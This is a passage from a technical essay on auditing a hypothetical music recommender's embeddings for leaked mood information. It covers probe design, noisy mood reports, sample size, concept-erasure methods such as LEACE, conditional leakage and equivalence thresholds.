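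A probe trained on other people could miss signs of mood that differ between listeners, such as the link between arousal and tempo in Greb and colleagues' data. The auditor can look for personal patterns by training a probe on each volunteer's earlier reports and computing the within-person score on later ones. This requires many reports per person. Zhang and colleagues had about 180 on average, whereas the invented service has 15.

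Another option is to predict the difference between two reports from the same person, which cancels out that person's usual level. *OAK-Mind* (2026) does this for mental health questionnaires answered at least 50 days apart, and tests its predictions on people not in the training data. An auditor using this design should give the probe the two embeddings but not the first mood report, since Kim and colleagues' results show how much a starting score can predict alone.

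### Timing

The auditor must also decide how long before each report to take the embedding. The invented service uses the one from the moment of the prompt, which gives the best chance of detecting a passing mood. Repeating the test with embeddings from an hour, six hours and a day earlier would show how quickly the information fades. If the within-person score falls to 0.50 after an hour, the service would have to act within the session to exploit the information. A between-person score should hardly change over a day.

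The test should not use any data recorded after the mood report being predicted. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mood Prediction of Patients With Mood Disorders by Machine Learning*, state that training data should not include measurements taken later than the test data. They trained on 18 days of wearable and phone data, tested on the next three days, and moved this window forward through the records of 55 patients.

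Even this design let some information from the test period into training. Cho and colleagues labelled each day with the patient's average mood over the following three days, so the labels for the last training days included moods from the test period. Leaving a few days unused between training and testing would have prevented this overlap. *TrustmeWatcher* left out one full day at each boundary for this reason. Cho and colleagues also chose the 18-day and three-day windows because that combination performed best, which probably made the reported AUROC of 0.70 somewhat too high.

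In an audit, retraining the recommender can add data from after the mood reports to the user vectors. If a service retrains all its user vectors in June, the auditor cannot pair them with mood reports from March and needs the time-stamped copies saved in March.

Training the representation on the test data does not always inflate the score. Kim and colleagues first trained the network that compressed their phone data on all participants, including those in the test set. When they repeated the analysis with a network trained only on the training set, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.72 for depression and rose from 0.69 to 0.72 for anxiety. The network never received symptom scores, which may be why including the test participants made so little difference.

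### When recommendations change the mood

Mood can affect the embedding through the listener's behaviour, but a recommender can also create dependence between the two by changing the listener's mood. Suppose it plays a listener several sad songs for reasons unrelated to mood, and the listener's mood drops. The session embedding encodes those songs, so a probe can use it to predict the low mood that follows, even though the listener did nothing to reveal it.

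This dependence is real and counts towards the mutual information between embedding and mood. A service could exploit it as easily as any other. To remove it, the service would have to change what it plays, because the information comes from the recommender's own choices. Removing proxies such as the time of day would not help.

Correct timing does not show whether mood influenced the choice of songs or the songs influenced mood, since the songs come before the report in either case. The problem is worse for reports given after a session. The regret ratings in *Before You Scroll Again*, for instance, describe how people felt about a session that had just ended. A model that predicts regret from the session may be detecting the session's effect rather than the person's mood when they opened the app.

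Asking volunteers how they feel before and after a session would help show whether the embedding reflects a mood they already had or one that arose during the session. If the embedding at the end of the session predicts the second report but doesn't improve the prediction once the probe also receives the first report, the mood was probably there from the start. If it does, the songs may have changed the mood, but so may something else, such as a phone call during the session.

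An experiment gives a clearer answer. The service could choose some songs at random in a small share of sessions. A listener's mood cannot influence a random choice, so if people given mournful songs report lower moods afterwards than people given other songs, and the difference is too large to be chance, the songs caused it. The auditor would have to include skipped songs in the comparison, because people may skip different songs when they feel low.

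## What do noisy and scarce mood reports do to the score?

The test measures how well a probe predicts reported mood (M'), not actual mood (M), however an auditor splits the data. People misread questions, answer carelessly or describe their whole day instead of the moment, and these errors usually pull the probe's score towards 0.5. With few volunteers, the score may be too high or too low.

### How reliable mood reports are

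Psychologists estimate two kinds of reliability for repeated mood reports. Within-person reliability is the share of the recorded changes in a person's mood that reflects real changes. Between-person reliability is the share of the recorded differences between people's average moods that reflects real differences.

The most direct way to measure within-person reliability is to ask the same question twice in one survey. Mood hardly changes in a minute, so any difference between the two answers is error, and the variance of the error is half the average squared difference:

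Var(e) = ½ × average of (M'₁ − M'₂)²

*Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies* (2024) recommends including such repeats in every study, even for questions that earlier studies have checked. *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM / EMA?*, a guide from the survey platform m-Path, puts the error at about 27% of within-person variance, or roughly 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so the within-person reliability of a single rating is about 0.73. The true reliability could be lower because some people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

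Many studies instead ask several questions about similar feelings and check how well the answers agree. *Changes in adolescents' daily-life solitary experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Bamps, Achterhof and colleagues, 2024) averaged four items for positive feelings and seven for negative ones. *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing* (2025) used four items for each, and *Emotional synchrony in family networks is linked to adolescent well-being* (2026) used nine positive items. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* (2026) collected reports for six months.

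| Source | Feelings | Within-person reliability | Between-person reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamps and colleagues | positive | 0.77–0.82 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Bamps and colleagues | negative | 0.70–0.78 | 0.91–0.97 |
| *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing* | positive | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing* | negative | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| *Emotional synchrony in family networks* | positive | 0.86 | 0.97 |
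| *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* | negative | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The between-person figure is usually the higher one, because many errors cancel out in a person's average.

Agreement between a person's answers to different questions cannot reveal an error that affects all of them, such as answering about the wrong period. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, describe a small study in which they phoned people during the day, asked for momentary ratings and then asked which period the person had been thinking of. After minimal training, 68% said they had focused on the moment before the call, compared with 98% after more thorough training. An auditor can therefore improve the labels by training participants thoroughly before collecting their mood reports.

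Asking more questions makes an average more reliable, but it also tires people. Song et al. point out that long surveys can make respondents less thorough. They conclude that their data support using single questions in studies with many repeated reports.

An auditor has to check what a published "reliability" measures. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood in a Non‐Clinical Sample* (Rohde, Homan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 11 single questions with 93 Swiss students. For "happy", it lists a reliability of 0.35 for persons and 0.65 for moments. The first is the share of variance between people, and the second is the remaining share, including all the error. Error-free reports could produce the same two numbers, so neither belongs in the corrections below.

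Changes are harder to measure than averages. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, Webb, Hilt and colleagues (2025) analyzed four trials of meditation apps, in which 412 people repeatedly rated how much they were dwelling on their problems or mistakes. The researchers split each person's ratings into two random halves. The averages of the two halves correlated at 0.89 in the trials of one app and 0.96 in the trial of the other, but the trends over three or four weeks correlated at only 0.50 and 0.77. A standard adjustment for using half the ratings raises the trend correlations to 0.67 and 0.87.

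Dwelling on problems is not the same as mood, but the difficulty also affects an auditor who predicts the difference between two mood reports. Subtracting the reports removes whatever mood they share and keeps the errors of both. If each report has reliability ρ and the two have a correlation of r, the reliability of the difference is:

(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

When mood reports have a within-person reliability of 0.73, the reliability of the difference between two reports is also 0.73 if the person's departures from their usual mood at the two times are uncorrelated. If the reports are an hour apart and those departures have a correlation of 0.5, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.46. An auditor using this design should therefore pair reports that are far apart in time.

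### Correcting an R²

Suppose a report equals the person's mood plus an error, M' = M + e, and the error is unrelated to both the mood and the embedding. The prediction then has the same covariance with the report as with the mood. The error does make the reports vary more, so their variance is Var(M)/ρ. For a calibrated prediction, R² is the squared covariance divided by the variances of the prediction and the outcome, which gives:

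observed R² = true R² × ρ

Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation. An observed within-person R² of 3% and a reliability of 0.73 imply a true R² of 4.1%, which raises the AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.59 by the conversion used earlier. *Parenting stress spirals and a gendered labour division over the Christmas holidays* (2026) found a within-person reliability of 0.59 for a single question about planning family tasks. If a mood question were that unreliable, the corrected AUROC would be only 0.60.

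For a score based on people's averages, ρ is the reliability of the average, which depends on the number of reports. If any two reports from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the average of k reports has a reliability of:

0.3k / (1 + 0.3(k − 1))

This is 0.87 for the 15 reports that each volunteer sent in the invented study.

### Correcting an AUROC for wrong labels

The invented service has only two labels, "low" and "not low". Let a be the share of the reports labelled "low" that came from people who did not feel low, and b the share of those labelled "not low" that came from people who did. AUROC compares pairs with one report from each group, so four things can happen:

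- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the probe ranks the pair correctly with probability AUROC.
- Both are wrong, with probability ab, and the probe ranks the pair "correctly" with probability 1 − AUROC.
- Only the "low" label is wrong, with probability a(1 − b). Neither person felt low, so the probe is right half the time.
- Only the "not low" label is wrong, with probability (1 − a)b. Both people felt low, and the probe is again right half the time.

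Adding these up gives the observed score, AUROC':

AUROC' − ½ = (1 − a − b)(AUROC − ½)

Suppose 30% of the invented service's "low" labels and 10% of its "not low" labels are wrong. The observed AUROC's distance from 0.5 is then 60% of its true size, so the observed 0.58 corresponds to a true AUROC of about 0.63. Information is roughly proportional to the square of that distance, so the embedding would carry about 0.03 bits about actual mood, compared with 0.012 bits about reported mood.

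This correction makes the strong assumption that, both among people who felt low and among those who did not, wrongly labelled reports have the same range of embeddings as correctly labelled ones. That is reasonable for accidental taps, which can happen in any mood. Ordinary imprecision is less likely to meet this assumption because it mostly mislabels people whose mood was close to the cut-off, and their embeddings should be less distinctive.

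If error makes up 27% of the variance in mood reports and everything follows a bell curve, about 25% of the "low" labels and 11% of the others are wrong. The label formula would then raise a score of 0.58 to 0.62, although the true value is 0.59. An auditor with detailed ratings should use the R² correction for imprecision and keep the label formula for slips and careless answers.

The auditor also has to find a and b, the chances of error in each direction. Asking the question twice shows how often people answer "low" and how often they change their answer. Those two facts aren't enough to determine a, b and the true share of low moods. Asking a third time would be enough if the errors were independent, but people asked the same question three times in a row may get annoyed and stop reading it.

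Both corrections apply to a finished set of predictions, so neither repairs the probe. A probe trained on wrong labels may have missed patterns it would have found with clean ones. If a signal shrinks to 60% of its size, an auditor needs about 2.8 times as many reports to detect it with the same confidence.

### Errors that raise the score

Both corrections assume that, for a given mood, reporting errors are unrelated to the embedding. If they are related, a probe can score well by predicting the errors, even when the embedding contains no information about mood.

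Response style, a person's habitual way of using a rating scale, can cause this. Suppose older and younger volunteers feel equally good, but the older half avoid the bottom of the scale, so only 23% of their reports fall below the cut-off, compared with 37% for the younger half. A probe that could only tell the two age groups apart would predict low reports with an AUROC of 0.58. Recommender embeddings contain information about age, so a probe could do this. Dividing by 0.6 to correct for noise would make the mistake worse.

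Comparing reports only with others from the same person removes the effect of a constant reporting style, but not of one that varies between sessions. For example, if tired volunteers leave the slider at its starting position, and that position counts as low, the probe can predict these reports from late-night listening.

Rating habits can also hide real differences. Stone and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which some groups received more painful pressure than others. Average pain ratings were the same in every group, because people rated each stimulus relative to the others they had felt. If people rate mood the same way, a habitually gloomy person's reports might average out to "neutral", and a between-person score would not reflect the gloom.

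Participants also miss many prompts. Rohde and colleagues received answers to 54.4% of their scheduled prompts over one week, and the six-month study in *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* had a response rate of about 29%. If non-response depends only on mood, the AUROC stays the same, because low-mood reports go missing at the same rate whatever the embedding. The AUROC can change if mood affects answering differently in different kinds of session.

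Suppose half of all sessions are parties and half are quiet evenings, and that people feel low in 30% of each. On quiet evenings, everyone answers 80% of prompts. At parties, people who feel low also answer 80%, but those who are enjoying themselves answer only 40%. Low moods then make up 46% of reports at parties and 30% on quiet evenings. A probe that recognises party music would have an AUROC of 0.58, although the music is unrelated to mood.

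Stone and colleagues report that people answer prompts less often while drinking or exercising, and that there is little evidence that mood affects whether they answer. But most of the evidence on mood relates missed prompts to the mood people reported at earlier prompts, since nobody knows how they felt when they did not answer.

A recommender audit has the advantage that the service can store embeddings at missed prompts too, so the auditor can train a second probe to predict whether someone answered. In the party example, this probe would predict response rates of 52% at parties and 80% on quiet evenings. Giving more weight to reports from sessions with low response rates, the usual remedy, would not help, because 46% of the party reports would still be of low mood. Sending a second prompt with a larger reward to a random sample of people who missed the first would help, if it arrived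 while they still remembered how they felt.

People who fill out a mood survey without being prompted may do so because of how they feel, so an audit should keep these reports separate from answers to scheduled prompts. About a quarter of the completed surveys in Rohde and colleagues' study were unprompted.

### Volunteers and ordinary users

Stone and colleagues suggest that people who agree to answer a survey several times a day are more likely than others to be conscientious, comfortable with technology and free of heavy demands at work or home. How closely their listening follows their moods may also differ from other people's.

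Even the direction of the difference is hard to guess. Bamps and colleagues started with 1,913 adolescents, and their two follow-up samples were only 5% and 11% of that size. Those who returned early in the pandemic had reported more psychological symptoms at the start than those who did not. Those who returned the following year had felt better when alone.

The service can compare volunteers' embeddings with those of its other users and give more weight to volunteers whose listening resembles that of under-represented groups. This corrects for differences in taste or age, but not for a difference in how mood affects listening, because the service has no mood reports from the people who declined.

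How participants are selected can also weaken the signal. Rohde and colleagues excluded applicants who reported a psychiatric disorder. If such a rule removes many of the lowest moods, real differences in mood shrink while the errors stay the same size, so reliability and R² both fall. A reliability estimate from one group may therefore be wrong for another.

### Data that pair listening with mood

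Few datasets include both listening and mood reports, and Jones and colleagues' Bristol data are the closest of them to the invented study. *SiTunes* (Grigorev, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines music recommendations with physiological signals and ratings of feelings. In *Emotion-aware Personalized Music Recommendation with a Heterogeneity-aware Deep Bayesian Network*, Jing, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a much larger dataset, EmoMusicLJ, from the older LJ2M.

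| Source | People | Mood reports | Reports per person | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 171 | 7,520 | 44 | four times a day for two weeks |
| Grigorev and colleagues | 30 | 2,006 | 67 | with each piece of music |
| Jing and colleagues | 15,233 | 154,742 | 10 | before choosing a song |
| *The BEATS Dataset* | 30 | 60 | 2 | before and after the three-week study |

The Bristol students reported their mood at set times and chose their own music, both of which an audit needs. They answered nearly 80% of the possible prompts. But not every report will come shortly after listening to music, so there are fewer than 7,520 usable pairs.

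EmoMusicLJ has far more people, and Jing and colleagues looked specifically for emotions that people reported before selecting music, because they wanted to rule out the song as the cause of the feeling. But each entry pairs one emotion word with one song, and the dataset has no skips or listening times. With about ten songs per person, it is much better suited to testing whether a user embedding reveals who tends to feel low than to testing session embeddings. The labels are also hard to compare. Jing and colleagues point out that two people who both write "happy" may not feel the same, and that fear of an exam differs from fear of a bee sting.

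*The BEATS Dataset* reports that SiTunes listeners did not control what played or when, so an auditor could not learn how their moods affected their choices. BEATS recorded 844 listening sessions, but the survey after each one asked only whether the playlist had served its purpose, such as relaxation. Listeners could answer yes in any mood, so their answers do not indicate how they felt. The 216 everyday listening sessions mentioned earlier are too few to train and test a probe.

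### What 1,650 reports are worth

Reports from one person resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than a report from someone new. If n reports come from people who sent m each, and two reports from the same person have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is approximately:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For positive feelings such as "cheerful", "happy" and "relaxed", Rohde and colleagues found that 25% to 36% of the variance was between people, so 0.3 is a reasonable value for r. With that value, the invented service's 1,650 reports carry about as much information as 317 independent ones (1,650 / (1 + 14 × 0.3) ≈ 317).

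With 317 independent reports, of which 30% are low, an AUROC of 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.036 and an approximate 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.65. Treating all 1,650 reports as independent would give an interval of 0.55 to 0.61, which is much too narrow.

Correcting for wrong labels widens the interval further. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the auditor divides each limit's distance from 0.5 by 0.6, which gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.75. The true score could be barely above guessing or high enough to be alarming. The correction cannot turn an inconclusive result into a detection, because an interval that includes 0.5 still includes it afterwards. The correction also assumes that a and b are known. If their sum could be between 0.2 and 0.5, the corrected score could be between 0.60 and 0.66, even before accounting for sampling error.

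Asking the same volunteers for more reports would barely help. As the number of reports per person, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of people divided by r, which is 367 for 110 volunteers. By the same formula, the Bristol study's 7,520 reports have an effective sample size of only about 540. To narrow the interval to 0.03 on either side of the score, the service would need about 600 volunteers with 15 reports each.

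The within-person score is an exception, because stable differences between people don't affect it and extra reports help more. More people are still needed if mood is related to listening in different ways for different people.

### Resampling people

The formula for effective sample size is exact for averages but only a rough guide for an AUROC. The bootstrap, which simulates repeating the study, gives a better interval. The auditor draws 110 volunteers at random from the original 110, allowing repeats, and includes all 15 of a volunteer's reports each time that person is drawn. The auditor then computes the AUROC of the existing held-out predictions for this sample, repeats both steps a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

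Drawing individual reports instead would treat them as independent and produce the interval of 0.55 to 0.61 again. The auditor can also use the same draws to compare the embedding with the clock, by computing both scores in each draw and looking at the spread of their difference. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals.

This procedure shows how much the score depends on which volunteers were tested, but not on which volunteers' data trained the probe. To include the effect of the training data, the auditor has to retrain the probe in every draw, keeping all copies of a volunteer in the same group so that the probe isn't trained on one copy and tested on another. With few volunteers, bootstrap intervals also tend to be somewhat too narrow, because no draw can include a kind of listener the study never recruited.

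### Learning curves

A learning curve shows whether a probe would benefit from more data. The auditor trains the probe on 22 volunteers, then on 44 and 66, and scores each version on the same held-out people. If the AUROC rises from 0.53 to 0.56 to 0.58, the probe was probably still improving at 66 volunteers, and the embedding may contain more information about mood than the probe could extract. If the last two scores are equal, this type of probe may be near its limit.

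The curve of score against number of training volunteers is hard to read in a small study. A rise of 0.02 between two points is much smaller than the uncertainty of 0.07 in either score. Auditors often smooth the curve by averaging over many random choices of training volunteers, but the smoothness is misleading because every point still comes from the same 110 people. Extending the curve to thousands of volunteers is even riskier, since a probe may need a certain amount of data before it can detect a complicated pattern. If the curve stays at 0.50, the probe could have too little data, or the embedding could contain no mood information.

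### Proxy labels and a few real reports

The service has millions of sessions without mood reports, and it could guess labels for them with little effort. For example, it could label a session "low" if most of its songs would score high on "Melancholy". A probe would predict these labels very well, but only because the embedding summarises the same songs.

Prediction-powered inference is a method for using such guesses without trusting them. It computes a result from the proxy labels of a large group, then uses a small group with both kinds of label to measure how far the proxy is off:

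corrected result = proxy result in the large group + (real result − proxy result in the small group)

Suppose the auditor wants to know how often people feel low in the tenth of sessions with the highest probe scores. The proxy labels 50% of 100,000 such sessions as low. Among the 165 volunteer reports in the top tenth, the proxy labels 52% as low, but the volunteers reported low moods in 40%. The proxy is 12 percentage points too high on these reports, and subtracting that from 50% gives a corrected estimate of 38%.

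The gain depends on how closely the proxy follows the reports. With unlimited proxy labels and the best possible weight on them, the method improves precision as much as multiplying the number of real reports by 1/(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between proxy and report. A correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to having a third more reports. A correlation of 0.2, roughly what one platform achieved in predicting its users' survey answers, is equivalent to having only 4% more. Without the weight, a proxy that weak would make the estimate less precise than using the volunteers' reports alone.

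The correction also assumes that the proxy is off by the same amount for volunteers and for everyone else. If volunteers play sad songs for comfort more often than other users, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many sessions the service adds. If the model that produces the proxy labels was trained on the reports used to correct it, it will look more accurate than it is. The correction moves the result towards what people reported, so any bias from response style or non-response remains in the result.

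A more accurate proxy would need a model that infers mood from everything the service records. To use it in an audit, the service would have to run the model on thousands of people who never volunteered, creating new mood data about them after deciding to stop using such data. The service would at least have to keep the inferred labels away from the recommender and delete them when the audit ends.

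## What does a low probe score establish?

Suppose the invented music service tries to remove the remaining mood information from its session embeddings, then repeats the study with 110 new volunteers. The probe's AUROC falls from 0.58 to 0.51. This shows only that one type of probe, trained on labelled reports from 66 people at a time, ranked other people's reports barely better than chance. The 95% interval, about 0.44 to 0.58, still includes the old score. The embeddings may also contain mood information that this probe would miss with any number of volunteers.

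### Probes that are too weak

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used adversarial training to remove the author's race from the internal vectors of a network that predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative. Some information about race remained, even though the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two equally sized groups. Elazar and Goldberg froze the vectors and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same data. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets new to both networks.

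The adversary had enough capacity and data to do better. It probably fell short because the vectors kept changing while it learned, whereas the new classifier trained on fixed vectors. Larger adversaries, and several adversaries at once, reduced the leak but never eliminated it.

Other removal methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but only against some probes. An embedding linearly guards mood if no linear probe predicts mood from it with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for log loss or any other convex loss function. As He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain, this is the case exactly when the average embedding is the same for both labels:

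E[Z | low] = E[Z | not low]

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

z′ = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the embedding's numbers vary together. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average and rescales the result so that its numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P then picks out the part along the one direction in which the two labels' averages differ. Finally, the method undoes the rescaling of that part and subtracts it from the embedding.

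Nonlinear probes can still find a lot of information when the averages are equal. For example, if the embeddings from low moods have the same average as the others but are more spread out, a small neural network can detect the difference, but a linear probe cannot. He et al. used LEACE to remove attributes from four image models' embeddings of celebrity photographs. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit LEACE, but the method guarantees that result, so it is not evidence of anything. On new photographs, the average AUROC was 0.538 to 0.554 for linear probes and 0.863 to 0.903 for neural networks, depending on the image model.

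In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they tried to remove patients' sex from embeddings of chest X-rays. One method applied LEACE after expanding the embeddings with random nonlinear features. Linear probes then scored close to 0.5, but nonlinear probes could still predict sex, with AUROCs of 0.831 to 0.905. Each setting had only one training run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

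Nonlinear erasure methods try to remove every kind of dependence between an embedding and an attribute. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train an encoder to minimise a measure of dependence that is zero only if the two are independent. In Parikh and colleagues' exploratory tests, Obliviator lowered probe scores for sex to between 0.500 and 0.514, but the AUROC for diagnosing fluid in the lungs also fell, from 0.84 to about 0.75.

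The erasure method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) kept more of the useful information than Obliviator did. After it removed gender from embeddings of short biographies, a classifier identified gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, while another classifier could still identify the person's profession in about 74% of cases. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at only 56% to 61%. Simai and colleagues also prove that their method removes the attribute completely under ideal conditions, including exact independence in the whole population, but they note that training on finite data may not reach those conditions. A low score after nonlinear erasure therefore still applies only to the probes that were tried.

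### Mood that shows only alongside something else

Even the best possible probe can score 0.5 on an embedding that completely reveals mood to an observer with a second piece of information. Suppose half of all listeners play sad songs when they feel low and cheerful songs otherwise, the other half do the opposite, and the session embedding records only whether the songs are sad. A probe can't predict mood from this embedding better than chance, but an observer who also knows which group a listener belongs to can infer it exactly.

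| Listeners | Mood | Songs | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | low | sad | 15% |
| First half | not low | cheerful | 35% |
| Second half | low | cheerful | 15% |
| Second half | not low | sad | 35% |

Mood is low in 30% of the sessions with sad songs and in 30% of those with cheerful songs, so I(Z;M) is zero. But anyone who also knows which half of the listeners a person belongs to (B) can work out the mood every time, so I(Z;M|B) is 0.88 bits, which is all the uncertainty about mood. This is the exclusive-or pattern, which He and colleagues use to show that complete independence does not rule out leakage once another variable is known.

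The user embedding might contain B, and by itself it would also carry no information about the current mood. An auditor who tested the two embeddings separately would then clear both, even though the service could read every listener's mood from the pair. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar case in which computer memory can hold complete information about a target while an observer who may read only a few cells gets none of it. The auditor should therefore give a probe both embeddings at once, and the probe has to be nonlinear because logistic regression misses such combinations.

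Removing mood information can also cause conditional leakage. Let W be an outcome that the recommender has to predict, such as whether the listener skips the next song. He et al. prove that if W is associated with mood, an embedding that can still linearly predict W cannot linearly guard mood both overall and among sessions with the same W.

To see why, take a linear score that averages g₁ for skipped songs and g₀ for the others. Assume it reveals nothing about mood beyond what the skip itself reveals, so that these two averages are the same in every mood. Let π_low and π_other be the shares of songs that people skip in low and other moods. The score's average then differs between the moods by:

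(π_low − π_other)(g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness overall requires this difference to be zero. If people skip more when they feel low, the first factor is not zero, so g₁ must equal g₀ and the score no longer predicts skips. Therefore, if a recommender's embeddings still predict skips linearly after LEACE, they must contain some mood information among skipped songs, played songs or both.

The forced leak is small if mood has little effect on skipping. Suppose people skip 40% of songs in a low mood and 30% otherwise, and the score separates skipped songs from played ones by one standard deviation in both moods. Among songs with the same outcome, the average score must then differ by 0.1 standard deviations between low and other moods, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53.

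He and colleagues found a much larger leak in 19,237 chest X-rays. The embeddings were meant for detecting a collapsed lung, and the attribute to remove was whether the patient had a chest tube. The two are strongly associated, and the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the best attack on the embeddings alone scored only 0.804, but the embeddings still revealed information beyond the diagnosis. Among images with the same diagnosis, an attack scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before LEACE. An auditor who compared only 0.804 with 0.886 might miss this leak. Clearing a session embedding because a probe on it scored lower than a prediction from the clock alone would be the same mistake.

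Removing an attribute can even increase conditional leakage. Parikh and colleagues removed sex from a representation of Dutch census records, which lowered the strongest probe's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.52 overall but raised it from 0.77 to 0.79 among people with the same job level. They had deliberately strengthened the association between sex and job level, whereas mood is probably less closely tied to what people play or skip. An auditor can check for conditional leakage by testing for mood among sessions with the same outcome, at the same time of day and from listeners with similar user embeddings. No list of such variables can be complete, so the auditor should report which ones were tested.

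### Averages that hide a few people

A leak that affects few people barely changes the overall score. Suppose the embeddings reveal nothing about when 99 of the 110 volunteers feel low, but give a within-person score of 0.80 for the other 11. The average within-person score is then only 0.53.

He and colleagues also tested, on the chest X-rays, a version of LEACE that removes the attribute separately within each diagnosis. Among images with the same diagnosis, logistic regression's average score was 0.624 with this version, compared with 0.606 with ordinary LEACE. The increase came entirely from images without a collapsed lung, where the score rose from 0.608 to 0.651.

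An auditor who picks out the highest-scoring people after seeing the results may find a leak that doesn't exist. With only 15 reports each, individual scores vary so much by chance that the 11 highest out of 110 would average about 0.80 even if the embeddings contained no mood information. The auditor has to choose groups such as teenagers or people who mostly listen at night in advance, or confirm an apparent leak with new reports from the same people.

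The study also has to include enough of the people at risk. A group that makes up 2% of users would supply about two of the 110 volunteers, too few to learn much about the group. If the recruiters exclude people with a psychiatric diagnosis, as Rohde and colleagues did, the results won't cover the listeners for whom a leak might matter most.

### Labels that miss the state that matters

The invented service's "low" label covers both anxious and sad people. Suppose half of the low reports come from anxious people, who skipped the last song 40% of the time, and half from sad people, who skipped it 20% of the time. Everyone else skipped it 30% of the time. The skip rate across all low reports is also 30%, so the skip carries no information about the label. But it carries about 0.010 bits about whether someone is anxious, sad or neither, almost as much as the 0.012 bits the service originally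 found about low mood.

The distinction could matter to a listener, because the sales assistants that Jiang and colleagues studied exploited a customer's situation more when the customer was anxious. The auditor could test for anxiety directly by asking volunteers about arousal as well as valence. A test for low mood might also miss a service's ability to use the embeddings to detect when people spend impulsively, since people may not feel bad when they do so.

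### Why no sample gives a general upper bound

Even with perfect labels and every possible probe, mood reports alone could not show that an unrestricted continuous representation contains little mood information. For example, the representation might be a single number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one case, the number is unrelated to mood, so the mutual information is zero. In another, the range is divided into K tiny cells of equal size, and the cells are marked at random, 30% of them "low" and the rest "not low". Each person's mood always matches the mark on their cell, so the number completely determines mood and the mutual information is 0.88 bits.

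Now draw N reports. Unless two of them fall in the same cell, each report in the second world has its own independent random mark, so the data look exactly like data from the first world. The chance that any two reports share a cell is at most:

N² / 2K

With 1,650 reports and a billion cells, this is about 0.14%.

Suppose an estimator gives an upper limit on the mutual information that is guaranteed to be correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the representation. In the second world, it must return 0.88 bits or more at least 95% of the time. The data in the first world are practically indistinguishable, so it must return 0.88 bits or more almost as often there. But 0.88 bits is the entropy of mood, which the auditor could have given as an upper limit without testing the embedding.

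Collecting more reports does not solve the problem, because a continuous number can always be divided into more cells. In practice an embedding has a finite number of possible values, but 120 numbers of 32 bits each can form 2³⁸⁴⁰ patterns, far more than the number of reports anyone could collect. This limit matters for mood because it rules out every useful upper bound, unlike the limit on lower bounds that McAllester and Stratos proved with a similar argument.

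To conclude from a low probe score that little mood information remains, an auditor must assume something about how mood depends on the embedding. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence is smooth, which here means roughly that people with similar embeddings have similar chances of feeling low. This is plausible for a recommender, because it gives similar recommendations to people with similar embeddings, and nothing in its training rewards dividing the embedding space into a billion cells to encode mood. However, an auditor cannot confirm the assumption from the mood reports.

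### A threshold set in advance

User representations are also unlikely to contain exactly zero mood information. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that almost everything is correlated with everything else, and therefore carries information about it. A more useful question is whether the amount is small enough to ignore.

An ordinary significance test cannot show that a probe's true AUROC is close to 0.5, because it only tests for evidence that the AUROC differs from 0.5. A study with ten volunteers would usually find no such evidence, so the smallest studies would be the most likely to clear a service. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the AUROC is negligibly above 0.5. The auditor decides beforehand that an AUROC below 0.55, for example, is negligible, and the service passes only if the upper confidence limit is below that value.

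Parikh and colleagues used a rule of this kind. They tested whether a model's final risk score revealed a patient's sex among patients with the same diagnosis, and required an upper limit of at most 0.55 after correcting for multiple tests. For fluid in the lungs, three training runs scored 0.510 to 0.515, with upper limits of 0.540 to 0.545, so all passed. For an enlarged heart, the scores were almost identical (0.514 to 0.516), but all three runs failed because their upper limits were 0.557 to 0.559. None of the 18 embeddings they tested similarly passed.

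The invented service would also fail, because its score of 0.51 has a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 0.57. Even if the true AUROC were 0.50, the service would need about 350 volunteers with 15 reports each to have an 80% chance of passing. The limit applies to reported mood. With the label errors assumed earlier, an AUROC of 0.55 for reported mood corresponds to 0.58 for actual mood.

The threshold should depend on how much harm a leak could do. Under the two bell curves used before, an AUROC of 0.55 still means about 41% of the top 1% of sessions by probe score are low, compared with 30% of all sessions. A service that sends a few carefully timed offers might profit from that difference.

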